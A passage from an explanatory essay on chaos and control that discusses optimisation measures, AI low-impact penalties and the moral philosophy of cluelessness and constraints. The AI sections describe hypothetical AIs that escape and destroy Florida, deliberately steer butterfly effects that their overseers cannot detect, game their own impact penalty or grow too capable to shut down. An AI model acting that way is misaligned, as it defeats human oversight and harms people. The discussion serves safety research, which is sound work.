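The newest methods are still being tested on simple systems. In *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control*, Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) use many trial simulations to refine a quick estimate of where to push. In two simplified models, this suppressed extremes better than the quick estimate alone, with pushes of similar or smaller size. They say that influencing real extreme weather is far from operational practice.

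### A butterfly with a forecast

A controller's push can be as small as a butterfly's, relative to the system it acts on, and chaos amplifies both in the same way, but the controller's push depends on the state of the system. In Lorenz's model, a push of 0.05 in a random direction is as likely to hasten a switch between wings as to prevent one. The program used its forecasts to choose the direction of each push, so the effects added up instead of cancelling out.

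This also gives a better answer to whose information to use. Suppose an outsider knows whether the control program is on but nothing about the current state of Lorenz's model. With the program off, the model would switch wings dozens of times in 8,000 steps, so the chance that it never switches is practically zero. With the program on and pushes of 0.05, the model stayed in one wing in 39 of 40 runs. Turning on the program therefore has a distributional impact of nearly 1 on this outcome, even for someone who could not predict any of the pushes.

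No comparable result exists for a butterfly's flap. An all-knowing observer can say that this flap leads to this tornado, but flaps in general do not make tornadoes more common. The butterfly would have a controller's influence only if somebody told it when to flap, using a forecast that was right more often than chance.

In the real atmosphere, the timing makes that very hard. Palmer allows a couple of weeks for rearranged molecules to change the pattern of storms, if they can change it at all, while the better version of Pangu-Weather gives useful forecasts for about nine days. Nobody can predict which way such a small disturbance will push the weather by the time it could matter. A controller who wants an effect within the nine days needs a disturbance much bigger than a flap. And if Palmer is right that forecasts have a fixed time limit however small the initial error, better measurements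 will never completely close the gap between how far ahead we can forecast and how long a flap takes to matter.

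## Do formal measures of an agent's impact and optimisation count mere disturbance?

A weather controller and a butterfly might both change which storms occur, but only the controller aims at a particular result. Researchers have tried to capture this difference in formulas, some to measure how powerfully an agent pursues its goals and others to design AI systems that do a job without changing much else. In both cases, a carelessly designed formula counts aimless disturbance as optimisation or impact.

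### Optimisation in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, proposed a measure in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. To use it, we rank the possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them. The agent's *optimisation power* is then

−log₂(fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

If the outcomes are not equally likely, the fraction becomes the probability of doing at least as well when nobody is trying to influence the result. Each extra bit halves this probability. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities are often extremely small. For example, someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

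Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. The best one scores 10 bits, because only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good. The second best scores 9 bits, the 512th scores 1 bit, and the worst scores 0.

Now compare two machines. One always brings about the best outcome, so it scores 10 bits every time. The other amplifies the hiss of an untuned radio and uses it to pick an outcome at random. The radio machine improves the odds of nothing, since every outcome still has a 1 in 1,024 chance. But its average score is

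10 − log₂(1 × 2 × 3 × … × 1,024) / 1,024 ≈ 1.44 bits.

The average is above zero because lucky picks score above zero and no pick can score below it. Half of the radio's picks score at least 1 bit, a quarter score at least 2, and about one pick in a thousand scores the full 10.

So Yudkowsky's measure, applied to actual results, gives some credit for mere disturbance, but the credit is small and hardly grows with the number of outcomes. With a million equally likely outcomes, the radio would still average about 1.44 bits, while the reliable machine would score about 20.

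Yudkowsky treats a highly optimised result as strong evidence that something was aiming for it. A commenter pointed out that a good score can also be evidence against this. If we know that one of these two machines produced the 32nd-best outcome, which scores 5 bits, it must have been the radio, because the reliable machine never does so badly.

### Scoring the odds instead of the result

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines the optimisation power of an action as the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This measure scores a machine's odds rather than its individual results, but it still gives the radio the same 1.44 bits.

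Subtracting the score expected under the default odds lowers the radio's score to 0 and the reliable machine's to 8.56. But a machine that always produces the 512th-best outcome then scores −0.44, although its rank is slightly better than the average of 512.5. The logarithmic score weights rare top outcomes so heavily that a gamble can outscore a steady, middling result.

A follow-up to the 2023 post describes a case in which the gamble is clearly worse. Three equally likely outcomes have values of 0, 3 and 4. One action always leads to the outcome worth 3. Another leads to 0 or 4 with equal probability, so it is worth 2 on average. Yudkowsky's measure gives the safe action 0.58 bits and the gamble 0.79.

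But a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a version that also uses the outcomes' values, measured from the worst outcome on the list. Adding a worse outcome to the list then changes the score, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

The follow-up sets out six conditions for a good measure:

1. It changes smoothly with the odds and the values.
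2. Multiplying all the values by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Adding the same amount to all the values makes no difference.
4. It is zero when the action leaves the average value unchanged.
5. It is higher for actions with a higher average value.
6. If someone chooses between two actions at random, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, weighted by how likely each is.

The follow-up proves that any measure meeting all six is just the gain in average value over the default, on some scale. The radio then scores exactly 0, as it should. But this is ordinary expected value, which everyone already had, and the hope was for something new, as Claude Shannon's measure of information had been. (The proof does leave open the possibility that a clever choice of scale would make the result more interesting.)

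All these measures also require a default, and choosing one can take most of the effort. One commenter on the 2023 post compared getting a taco in Berkeley, which is easy, with getting one in a desert. The desert taco should count as the greater feat, but it will score higher only if the default odds already reflect how rare tacos are in deserts.

### Explosions

A change in the odds need not help anyone reach a goal. Suppose an explosion rules out 960 of the 1,024 outcomes, and the 64 that remain are equally likely and spread evenly through the ranking. This is a large change in the odds, with a total variation distance of 0.94, but good outcomes are no more probable than before, and the explosion's average score is about the same as the radio's.

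| Act | Chance that the outcome changes | Total variation distance | Average optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio picks at random | 0.999 | 0 | 1.44 bits |
| Explosion leaves 64 outcomes | 0.999 | 0.94 | about 1.4 bits |
| Machine always gets the best outcome | 0.999 | 0.999 | 10 bits |

(The first column assumes that the outcome would otherwise have come from a separate random draw.)

Trajectory divergence, distributional impact and *targeting* are therefore three different quantities. Targeting means making a chosen kind of outcome more probable. All three acts almost always change what happens. The explosion and the reliable machine also change the odds, but only the reliable machine makes an outcome that somebody wants more probable.

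Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure, described in the follow-up, that separates targeting from the rest. It starts with the disturbance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the default odds and the new ones. It then gives credit only for the smallest disturbance that could have produced an equally good average result. Any further disturbance is wasted motion. The radio scores 0, and so does the explosion if it leaves the average value unchanged. Garrabrant's measure meets every condition on the list except the sixth. (As written, it gives the reliable machine an infinite score, because that machine rules out outcomes the default allows. Swapping the two sets of odds in the formula gives 10 bits.)

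Unlike the other two quantities, targeting depends on a preference. Most people would rank a ruined building near the bottom, but a demolition crew would rank it at the top, so the same blast would score highly by their ranking.

Yudkowsky requires that a supposed preference make later events easier to predict. Without this condition, we could work out the preference from the result and count any accident as optimisation. Whatever pattern 30 coin tosses produce, we could suppose that somebody wanted exactly that pattern and credit them with 30 bits. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport in a strange city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. If a road were closed, the friend would find another, whereas an explosion does not adjust to obstacles to reach a particular result.

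### The world with and without an AI

People who worry about powerful AI systems want to limit their impact. Filling a cauldron or making a few paper clips is harmless unless the AI uses the whole planet for the job. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Stuart Armstrong suggested giving the AI a simple goal, such as making up to a thousand paper clips, and subtracting a penalty for its impact on the world.

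The penalty compares the world in which the AI runs with the world in which it does not. To make "does not run" precise, Armstrong imagined sending the AI's program down a wire where a chance event occasionally erases it. Comparing exact worlds would be useless, because every exact world either contains the running AI or lacks it, so the total variation distance would be 1 even if the AI did nothing harmful.

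He therefore proposed coarse-graining the worlds by a huge number of measurements, such as every country's economic output, the volume of sewage in every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. An AI that took over the world would find it hard to leave all of these unchanged.

Armstrong noticed that chaos makes the order of the calculation crucial. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of 100 stretches of coast, and running the AI will affect which one in a way nobody can predict. With or without the AI, each stretch has a 1% chance of being hit. If we estimate both sets of odds and then compare them, the difference is 0. If we instead compare the two worlds directly and then average over everything we don't know, the hurricane strikes a different place 99% of the time, and the AI appears to have a vast impact. Armstrong chose the first method, which measures distributional impact,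 over the second, which measures trajectory divergence.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) added that an AI's ignorance helps here. If it cannot predict a chaotic event, it will probably assign the event similar probabilities whether or not it is present. A penalty based on those probabilities would mostly ignore accidental butterfly effects but still catch large, deliberate changes.

One formula in the paper sets the penalty equal to the largest difference in the probability of any single coarse-grained world:

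R = max over w of |P(w, given that the AI runs) − P(w, given that it does not)|.

This formula can give a low value even when an act changes the odds greatly, as the explosion shows. The blast raises the probability of each surviving outcome from 1/1,024 to 1/64, so R is only 0.015, although the total variation distance is 0.94. If the future were spread evenly over a billion outcomes both with and without the AI, R could not exceed one billionth, even if the two sets of outcomes had nothing in common. Armstrong and Levinstein want more coarse-grained worlds than there are particles in the reachable universe. Their formula would detect an AI that forces the world into one particular state, but it could miss one that merely wrecks things. They allow for "softer" versions, and adding up all the differences, as Armstrong had suggested in 2012, avoids the problem.

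Another of their proposals measures impact by how hard it is to detect. Imagine an ideal reasoner who looks at the world 50 years later and receives randomly chosen pieces of data about it. If she needs only a little data to tell whether the AI ever ran, its impact was high. If she needs nearly all the data in existence, its impact was low. Chaos might move every molecule in the atmosphere, and she could perhaps work out the cause from a complete record of them, but not from a small sample. (In the printed formula, the penalty rises with the amount of data she needs, which would punish the AI for being hard to detect. It should fall instead.)

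An AI with no impact would be useless, so Armstrong and Levinstein also looked for ways to allow the effects people want. In one, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the AI does not run, a random process picks the stock instead, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the one that does best. The penalty compares only worlds in which the recommended stock does best. The AI can therefore make that success far more probable without penalty, which amounts to about 10 bits of targeting, as long as the rest of the world looks as it would if the random process had picked the best stock by luck. They call such an AI a "probability pump".

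### Destroying Florida to cancel a sneeze

Yudkowsky objected to the 2012 proposal in the comments. He expected such an AI to use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back to the course it would have taken without the AI.

The same discussion gives an example of how this could go wrong. Someone asks the AI a harmless question about a computer program. The answer makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI works this out, escapes, and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can, because Florida would have been destroyed in the world without the AI.

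Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Armstrong with the post, replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. The AI would have a reason to act only if it could predict that the sneeze would prevent the hurricane. To predict that, it would need nearly perfect information about nearly all the other influences on the weather.

The odd-or-even sum shows how demanding this is. Suppose the AI controls one number and has a separate 90% chance of being right about whether each of 20 others is odd or even. Changing its own number shifts the chance of an odd total by 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. With 100 other numbers, the shift is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if the AI is 99% sure of each of the 20, the shift is about 0.67. A slight increase in knowledge can therefore take an AI from practically no control over a chaotic event to a great deal.

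Yudkowsky answered that a single predictable case would be enough to cause trouble, even if it had nothing to do with the weather. For example, the AI's answer might lead a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI might then go to extraordinary lengths to reunite them.

*Low impact*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the opposite danger under the name "chaotic permissiveness". Suppose the penalty depends on how far the AI's actions move the molecules of the atmosphere. Because of the butterfly effect, any action will eventually move all of them, so every action has the same enormous penalty. The penalty then cannot affect the AI's choice, and would not deter it from sending a hurricane wherever it finds that useful.

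The fault might not appear during testing. An AI with a crude picture of the world would believe that most actions affect only a few things, and would choose cautious plans. If it later learned enough physics to realise that every action affects everything, the penalty would stop working, perhaps after the AI had become too capable to shut down.

Counting only foreseeable effects would solve this, but the Arbital page raises the worry that the AI might then be free to release a poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt.

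The answer depends on the coarse-graining. Suppose a poison will kill one person in a thousand in a city of 100,000. Each resident's chance of survival falls by only 0.001, so a penalty based on the largest change for any one person would be tiny. But the city can expect about 100 extra deaths, and the probability of at least 50 extra deaths rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A penalty that includes the total number of deaths would therefore be much larger, even though nobody could predict which residents would die.

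### Butterfly effects on purpose

In 2019, AI safety researchers collected objections to impact measures in an online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. One contributor observed that both ignorance and conscience restrain people. Taking a different route to work may change who is born, but nobody counts this as an impact the commuter is responsible for, because nobody could have predicted it. An AI might be able to predict such effects. If its designers exempt butterfly effects from the impact penalty, they may give it a reason to cause them deliberately. Later experiments in steering simulated storms make this less far-fetched than it seemed in 2019.

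Whether a probability-based penalty would catch a deliberate butterfly effect depends on whose probabilities it uses. Suppose an AI can choose among many tiny nudges and knows which of the 100 stretches of coast each would send the hurricane to. For the AI, choosing a nudge raises one stretch's chance of being hit from 1% to 100%, which is a total variation distance of 0.99. Its human overseers don't know where each nudge would send the hurricane, so for them every stretch still has a 1% chance and the distance is 0.

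A penalty based on the AI's own probabilities would therefore register the nudge. More generally, an AI cannot aim at an outcome unless it expects its action to make that outcome more likely, and the penalty measures that expected change. The penalty would apply to deliberate butterfly effects but not accidental ones. The 2019 contributor suggested limiting the AI's ability to model the effects of its actions. That would work for the same reason, but it would also make the AI less useful.

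This protection lasts only as long as the AI uses the same probabilities to plan and to calculate its penalty. If it plans with a detailed model and calculates the penalty with a cruder one, it can steer in ways the penalty does not count. Armstrong and Levinstein had a similar worry about their design, in which the AI calculates its own penalty. They asked what would happen if the AI modified the part of itself that estimates probabilities. Even a change in how it processes its inputs might alter what the penalty measures.

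Small permitted effects can also add up. Suppose an AI may shift the chance of any one event by no more than 0.01, and it raises its favoured side's chance of winning each of 100,000 independent contests from 50% to 51%. Its side can expect 1,000 extra wins. The standard deviation of the total is only about 158, so the total variation distance for the whole series is above 0.99. The breakfast cook who swings one close election may deserve to count as low impact, but a cook who can predict thousands of capricious voters does not. Armstrong and Levinstein raise the related problem of many AI systems that each have a low impact but together have a high one.

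Daniel Filan, another contributor to the 2019 discussion, doubted that any of this could work without a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge what matters. Even the heat from a computer would eventually change the weather and who is born, so somebody has to decide which of these changes count. Filan suspected that if designers could teach an AI to make that distinction, they could teach it human values directly and would not need to limit its impact.

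Another possible way around chaos, also raised in the discussion, is to measure what remains achievable instead of what happens. If an AI breaks a vase, it becomes harder to satisfy anyone who wants vases, whatever the weather does afterwards, so butterfly effects would not swamp the measure. But designers would still have to choose which abilities to include. If they chose at random, the measure might mostly cover abilities to produce particular arrangements of air molecules.

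Overseers who have to judge the AI from outside can detect steering by comparing the odds with the AI switched on and off, even if they understand none of its individual actions, as with the program that kept Lorenz's model in one wing. But they may not know the AI's goal. If it can send the hurricane anywhere, and they think it equally likely to target any of the 100 stretches of coast, they will still give each stretch a 1% chance of being hit. Before the storm arrives, their odds are therefore the same for an AI that steers perfectly towards an unknown goal as for the radio.

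Armstrong's 2012 post contains an idea that would tell them apart. It starts from the claim that an unrestrained superintelligent AI's goal is the most important thing to know about it, whereas a low-impact AI's goal should hardly matter. If the overseers learned that the AI wanted the hurricane to strike one particular port, their forecast for that port would jump from 1% to nearly 100%. Learning what somebody hoped the radio would pick would not change their forecast.

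## Do actual outcomes matter morally when nobody's odds have changed?

Suppose a kidnapper is going to kill one of six hostages and rolls a fair die under a cup to choose the victim. Before anyone looks, you roll the die again. Given what anyone knows, each hostage has a 1 in 6 chance of dying whether or not you reroll. But there is a 5 in 6 chance that the second roll gives a different number, and then someone dies who would have lived if you hadn't rerolled.

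A hidden camera later shows that the first roll was a two, Ben's number. The second was a five, Ella's number, so the kidnapper killed Ella. On one account of harm, which MacAskill and Mogensen discuss, an act harms someone only if she would have been better off without it. Ella meets that condition, since she would have lived if you hadn't rolled again, and by the same reasoning you saved Ben's life. Yet beforehand neither of them had any reason to ask you to roll again or to beg you not to.

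If you had peeked and seen that the die showed a two, you would have cut Ben's chance of dying from certainty to 1 in 6 and raised everyone else's from zero to 1 in 6, so the other five could fairly have complained. Since you didn't peek, it seems natural to say that Ella was worse off because of you but that you did not wrong her. This conclusion is difficult to reconcile with several well-known moral theories.

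### Clueless about what is best

*Objective consequentialism* is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, counting all of them until the end of history. Everyday acts unpredictably change the outcomes of a great many chance events, mostly for people not yet born, so nobody can know which act is right. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*, and Lenman pressed it with his story of the bandit who spares Hitler's ancestor.

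Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to explain why an act's unforeseeable good and bad effects don't cancel out. Suppose that helping an old lady across the road is worth 1 and also has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Most of these cancel, but the remainder is typically about 80, and it grows with the square root of the number of effects. Helping her therefore turns out better overall in only about 50.4% of cases. With a million later effects, the figure is 50.04%.

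Greaves accepts that we are clueless about which act will turn out better, but she denies that we need to know, because we can choose the act with the higher expected value. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. These later effects make the possible results vary enormously, but they add nothing to the average. The expected value of helping is still 1, so you should help.

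Lenman objected that this depends on the *principle of indifference*, under which we give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle contradicts itself if applied without limits. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you might give "red" and "not red" a probability of 1/2 each, or list ten colours and give red 1/10. Greaves replies that this contradiction rules out only the unlimited version. Medical statisticians rely on something like the principle when they start with no view about whether a drug works, and the two stories about the dictator match each other far better than "red" matches "not red". Hájek remains sceptical of the principle even in these simple cases.

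Mixing, like Shiller's argument about history, supports Greaves's conclusion in another way. Both suggest that the long-run odds are nearly the same after either act because of how the world works, regardless of what we know about it. This is weaker than Greaves's claim that the odds are exactly the same. If enough is at stake in the far future, a tiny difference in the odds could outweigh one safe crossing, and we would have no idea which act it favored.

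### When the odds shift but nobody knows which way

Greaves thinks cluelessness is a real problem in what she calls *complex* cases. In these, we have some reason to think one act's unforeseen effects would tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is paying for bednets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths that the nets prevent. But the survivors also make the population larger, have children of their own and may affect how many children other families choose to have. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population is good or bad overall. Another worry, which Greaves credits to Emily Clough, is that health services paid for by outsiders may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own.

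Distributing millions of nets probably does change the odds of a larger population, so it has a distributional impact, but we cannot tell whether that impact is good or bad. This uncertainty does not come from the butterfly effect. The arguments about population also don't come in matching pairs, as the stories about the dictator do, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to treat those arguments as evenly balanced.

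Greaves considers representing this kind of doubt by a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a donation brings a guaranteed benefit worth 1 and has later effects worth either +100 or −100. If the good and bad effects are equally likely, the expected value is 1, and you should donate. If you can say only that the probability of the good effects is between 40% and 60%, the expected value could be anything from −19 to +21. Doubling the guaranteed benefit only moves the range to between −18 and +22.

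Your options then depend on which rule you adopt. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative does better under every probability in the range, so you may donate or not. A strict rule forbids an act if some alternative does better under even one probability in the range, so it forbids both donating and not donating.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose "bracketing", or setting aside the consequences we are clueless about. In the "bottom-up" version, we leave out everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better and add up the effects on the rest. This counts a child who would sleep under a net but leaves out most people in the distant future. In the "top-down" version, we look for the largest groups of people for whom we can tell which option is better, and rely on those verdicts. Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours helping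 people in the near term over trying to improve the distant future.

Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone with such preferences might pay for a series of swaps and end up with the option they started with, though Kollin and colleagues argue that a natural extension of the method to sequences of choices avoids this. The bottom-up version, unlike the top-down version, can also favour an option that is worse however the uncertainty turns out. Our acts also change who is born, so anyone using the method person by person has to decide whether a happy person who exists only because of a donation counts as better off for it.

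Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's four authors, argues elsewhere that our evidence about the future is so poor that we often cannot say whether any act makes the world better overall. A 2026 contest invited people to refute him or find a way round his conclusion. According to *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, there had been little public response to his argument and no definitive critique. One entry, Impartial Partially's *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), defends the person-by-person method. *Reasons to Act on Your Best Guess* opposes DiGiovanni, and the discussion there is partly about whether a definite answer is arbitrary when the evidence doesn't determine one.

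None of this complicates the hostages' case, because we know the second roll leaves each hostage's chance at exactly 1 in 6.

### A doomsday device and a coin

Hájek thinks objective consequentialism has a worse problem than our ignorance of consequences. Suppose you help an old lady instead of going to the pub. Going to the pub then has no actual consequences to compare with those of helping her. We have to ask what would have happened if you had gone, and he thinks there is usually no detailed truth about that.

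Hájek imagines a psychopath considering connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. Because the coin could land either way, it is not true that billions of people would die if the psychopath connected the device, nor that they would survive. A theory that judges acts only by what would happen therefore has trouble condemning one of the worst acts imaginable. Someone might answer that connecting the device would certainly expose everyone to a terrible risk, which is bad in itself. Hájek replies that this counts the badness of being in danger but leaves out the much greater badness of dying.

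He proposes judging an act by its expected value, using objective chances. With eight billion people alive, connecting the device means four billion expected deaths, so it is plainly wrong.

The proposal has three advantages. An act that nobody performs still has chances attached to it, even though it has no consequences. Clumsiness matters much less, because reaching the pub a millisecond earlier or later hardly affects the chances of what follows. And we often need only to compare expected values, not calculate them. Nobody can calculate the expected value of giving to Oxfam or of going on a killing spree, but we can be almost certain which is higher.

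But the proposal works only if there are chances for almost everything we care about, and philosophers disagree about what chances are. This disagreement matters in the case of the die under the cup. Once the kidnapper had rolled a two, Ben's death was in a sense already certain unless someone interfered, so by that standard the second roll did change everyone's odds. Hájek's theory is unaffected, because it adds up the expected deaths, and one death is expected either way. Anyone who thinks that each person's odds matter separately has to say whether they mean the chances in the world or the chances given what people know.

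Hájek also offers a version that uses a person's credences, provided they are reasonable. When reasonable beliefs are too vague to favour either act, he thinks there is no fact about which act is right, so there is nothing for us to be clueless about.

On either version, how the coin lands does not affect whether the psychopath acted wrongly, but it makes an enormous difference to how good the world is. In Hájek's theory, chances matter only because outcomes matter, so the theory does not imply that Ella's death is unimportant.

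### Driving to the shops

Many people reject consequentialism because they think it is worse to kill than to fail to save. In a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are driving to rescue five people from the tide, and someone who cannot get out of the way in time is blocking the only road. Most people think you may not run over that person to save the five. Philosophers call a rule against doing so a *constraint* on doing harm.

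The second roll of the die scores very differently under constraints. Suppose a killing counts against an act twice as much as saving a life counts in its favour. The second roll changes nobody's odds, but it has a 5 in 6 chance of killing one person and saving another, so its average score is 5/6 × (1 − 2), or about −0.83.

*Chaos and Constraints* (Nye 2014) describes a hermit who does little but tend his garden and lie curled up. Because of the butterfly effect, his small movements over a lifetime will almost certainly help to cause some disasters and prevent others. He should expect to kill about as many people as he saves, say *N* of each, and he also keeps himself alive. But if moral constraints forbid killing one person to save five, they also forbid killing *N* to save *N* + 1. They would therefore require the hermit, and the rest of us, to waste away or commit suicide. Nye finds this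 absurd and concludes that there are no such constraints.

MacAskill and Mogensen reach a similar result using the example of a drive to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other people, which may change which children they conceive. They estimate that you have probably altered a conception once you have affected 700,000 days of people's lives, though their assumption of one child per lifetime suggests that about 30,000 would be enough. An American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. So some of the people who exist because of your trip will kill somebody on the road, and others will exist instead of people who would have done so.

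The victims need not owe their existence to your trip. A driver who was born only because of your trip can easily kill a neighbour who would have been born anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owed their existence to what you did.

If the trip to buy milk eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, counting killings double gives it a score of −1,000, which the benefit of having milk can't outweigh. By this reasoning, you should do as little as possible. *The Paralysis Argument* presents this conclusion as a reason to doubt the usual constraints.

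They also call chaos theory a red herring in this debate. Small changes can have large effects in systems that are not chaotic, and a chaotic system's attractor keeps its large-scale behaviour stable. Repeatedly doubling a number, which is not chaotic, turns an error of 0.001 into one of more than 1,000 in twenty steps, while the error in the chaotic doubling map can never exceed 1. Their own argument needs only the biology of conception. But stable large-scale behaviour doesn't answer Nye. If you cause the usual number of tornadoes to strike different towns, different people die, and a constraint on killing applies to those deaths even if the total is unchanged.

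Both arguments depend on how we pair outcomes. A believer in constraints, like the doctor who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, needs to know who would otherwise have lived. If Hájek is right that there is often no truth about this, the score of −1,000 has no clear meaning. Part of the problem would still remain, because some theories of constraints depend on which deaths an act produced through a chain of events, and Nye expects some of the deaths in a tornado to count.

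*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, credits David O'Brien with the suggestion that constraints apply only to harm we intend. This would excuse the driver, who wants only groceries. Nye rejects the suggestion because of cases where you could save five people either by taking one healthy person's organs or by driving over four people to fetch medicine. You would intend harm only to the organ donor, so the rule would favour killing the four. He also rejects limiting constraints to victims we can identify, because it would be better to shoot one known person than to press a button that sends robots to kill four strangers picked from a worldwide database.

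The blog post suggests that our intuitions about killing depend mostly on how vividly we picture the victim. That would make constraints on distant, anonymous harm seem silly, but the familiar constraints may have no better basis.

One may also doubt that doing nothing is as innocent as the Paralysis Argument requires. Staying at home also leads to one particular future with its own deaths. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie still until she suffocates, you have hardly just *allowed* her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they are not completely confident that their argument favours sitting still, but they think cases like the earthquake are unusual.

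Their own solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits might then be large enough to justify the harm. But they write that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity", so this excuses only people who do little else.

### If nobody's prospects are worse

A less demanding reply is that an act wrongs nobody if it leaves everyone's prospects at least as good as before. For any particular person, you can imagine a chain of events through which your drive helps them as easily as one through which it hurts them. You benefit by getting the milk, and nobody else has reason to expect to be worse off.

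In *Should we wish well to all?*, Hare (2016) defends the idea that it should be fine to do what is best in expectation for every member of a group. When you deal with one person, it is fine to do what is best for her in expectation, and dealing with a group can often be broken down into dealings with individuals.

A variant of the hostages' case makes this persuasive. Suppose a sponsor will pay each of the six £1,000 if you roll again. Rolling again would leave each of them with the same chance of dying and an extra £1,000, so all six ask you to do it. A strong constraint on killing would still forbid it, because you would probably kill someone who would otherwise have lived, but it is hard to see for whose sake you would be refusing.

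MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance with a computer that prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when stopping would cause more than one patient on board to die. Everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. Most people still feel the town should not buy it.

This is a good objection to the reply as it stands, but the ambulance will one day approach a pedestrian in plain view and run her over when it could have stopped. At that moment, anyone watching can see that the computer has raised her chance of dying from almost nothing to almost certainty. The driver who goes out for milk sets up no such moment. Most people would accept a vaccine that kills one child in a million, whom nobody could have identified beforehand, and saves a hundred, although it too kills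 a child who would have lived. So perhaps unchanged prospects excuse an act unless it commits someone, or some machine, to sacrificing an identifiable person later.

Their second case needs a different answer. An arms trader can sell weapons to a dictator who will use them to murder civilians, and who will buy them elsewhere if the trader refuses. The sale changes neither the civilians' odds nor, in all likelihood, what happens to them, yet it seems wrong. The trader knowingly takes part in murder, and unchanged odds don't excuse that. The shopper's case differs because a shopper isn't helping anyone carry out such a plan.

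MacAskill and Mogensen's closest analogy to the drive is a sealed box containing enchanted dice. You get $1 for shaking it. If the total is below average, someone's life is saved, and if it is average or above, someone dies. They think that believers in constraints must refuse to shake the box, and so should refuse to drive. But the odds are slightly uneven, because an exactly average total also leads to a death. With two ordinary dice, the chance of a death is 21 in 36, or 58%, so shaking the box makes people's prospects worse on the whole. MacAskill and Mogensen leave the number of sides unknown, and with enough sides the imbalance nearly disappears. Many people would probably still refuse, perhaps because they picture a stranger who, unlike the hostages, was in no danger until the box was shaken.

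Nye's example of a button that kills four strangers doesn't count against the reply either, because pressing it slightly raises everyone's risk and leads to three more deaths than shooting one person. The example shows that we cannot ignore deaths just because they are distant or anonymous, but it doesn't show that we must avoid an act that makes no one's death more likely.

### What to regret

Even if you did not wrong Ella, you might wish you had left the cup alone. The camera recorded the first roll, so there is a definite fact about what would have happened. Now suppose you had left the cup alone and Ben had died. His mother might wish you had rolled again, since he would then have had a 5 in 6 chance of living. But there may be no fact about who would have died instead. You can learn whom you saved and whom you doomed if you roll again, but only who died if you don't.

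Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, distinguishes what an all-knowing, rational being with the appropriate interests would want a person to do from what that person has most reason to do. We might mean either by what the person objectively ought to do, and he argues that the two sometimes differ. In the die example, knowing the result could affect what someone wants. An all-knowing friend of Ella's would have wanted you to leave the cup alone, while such a friend of Ben's would have wanted you to roll. Someone who cared equally about all six people would have had no preference, even knowing both numbers.

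Hájek cites another of Hare's examples, a red and black wheel like the croupier's. If you turn down a spin, Hare says, there is no fact about whether you would have got red, because you could have spun the wheel in many slightly different ways. If red would have won you a prize, you can regret giving up a chance of winning, but not missing a prize you would have won.

Khoo (2022), in *No fact of the middle*, uses regret to argue against hidden facts about what would have happened, meaning facts that do not follow from any ordinary facts about the world. If there were such facts, we could not know them, so we would be unsure whether regret was fitting even in cases where we clearly do know. The psychopath whose coin lands heads has every reason to regret connecting the device, and he can know this without knowing how any other coin would have landed.
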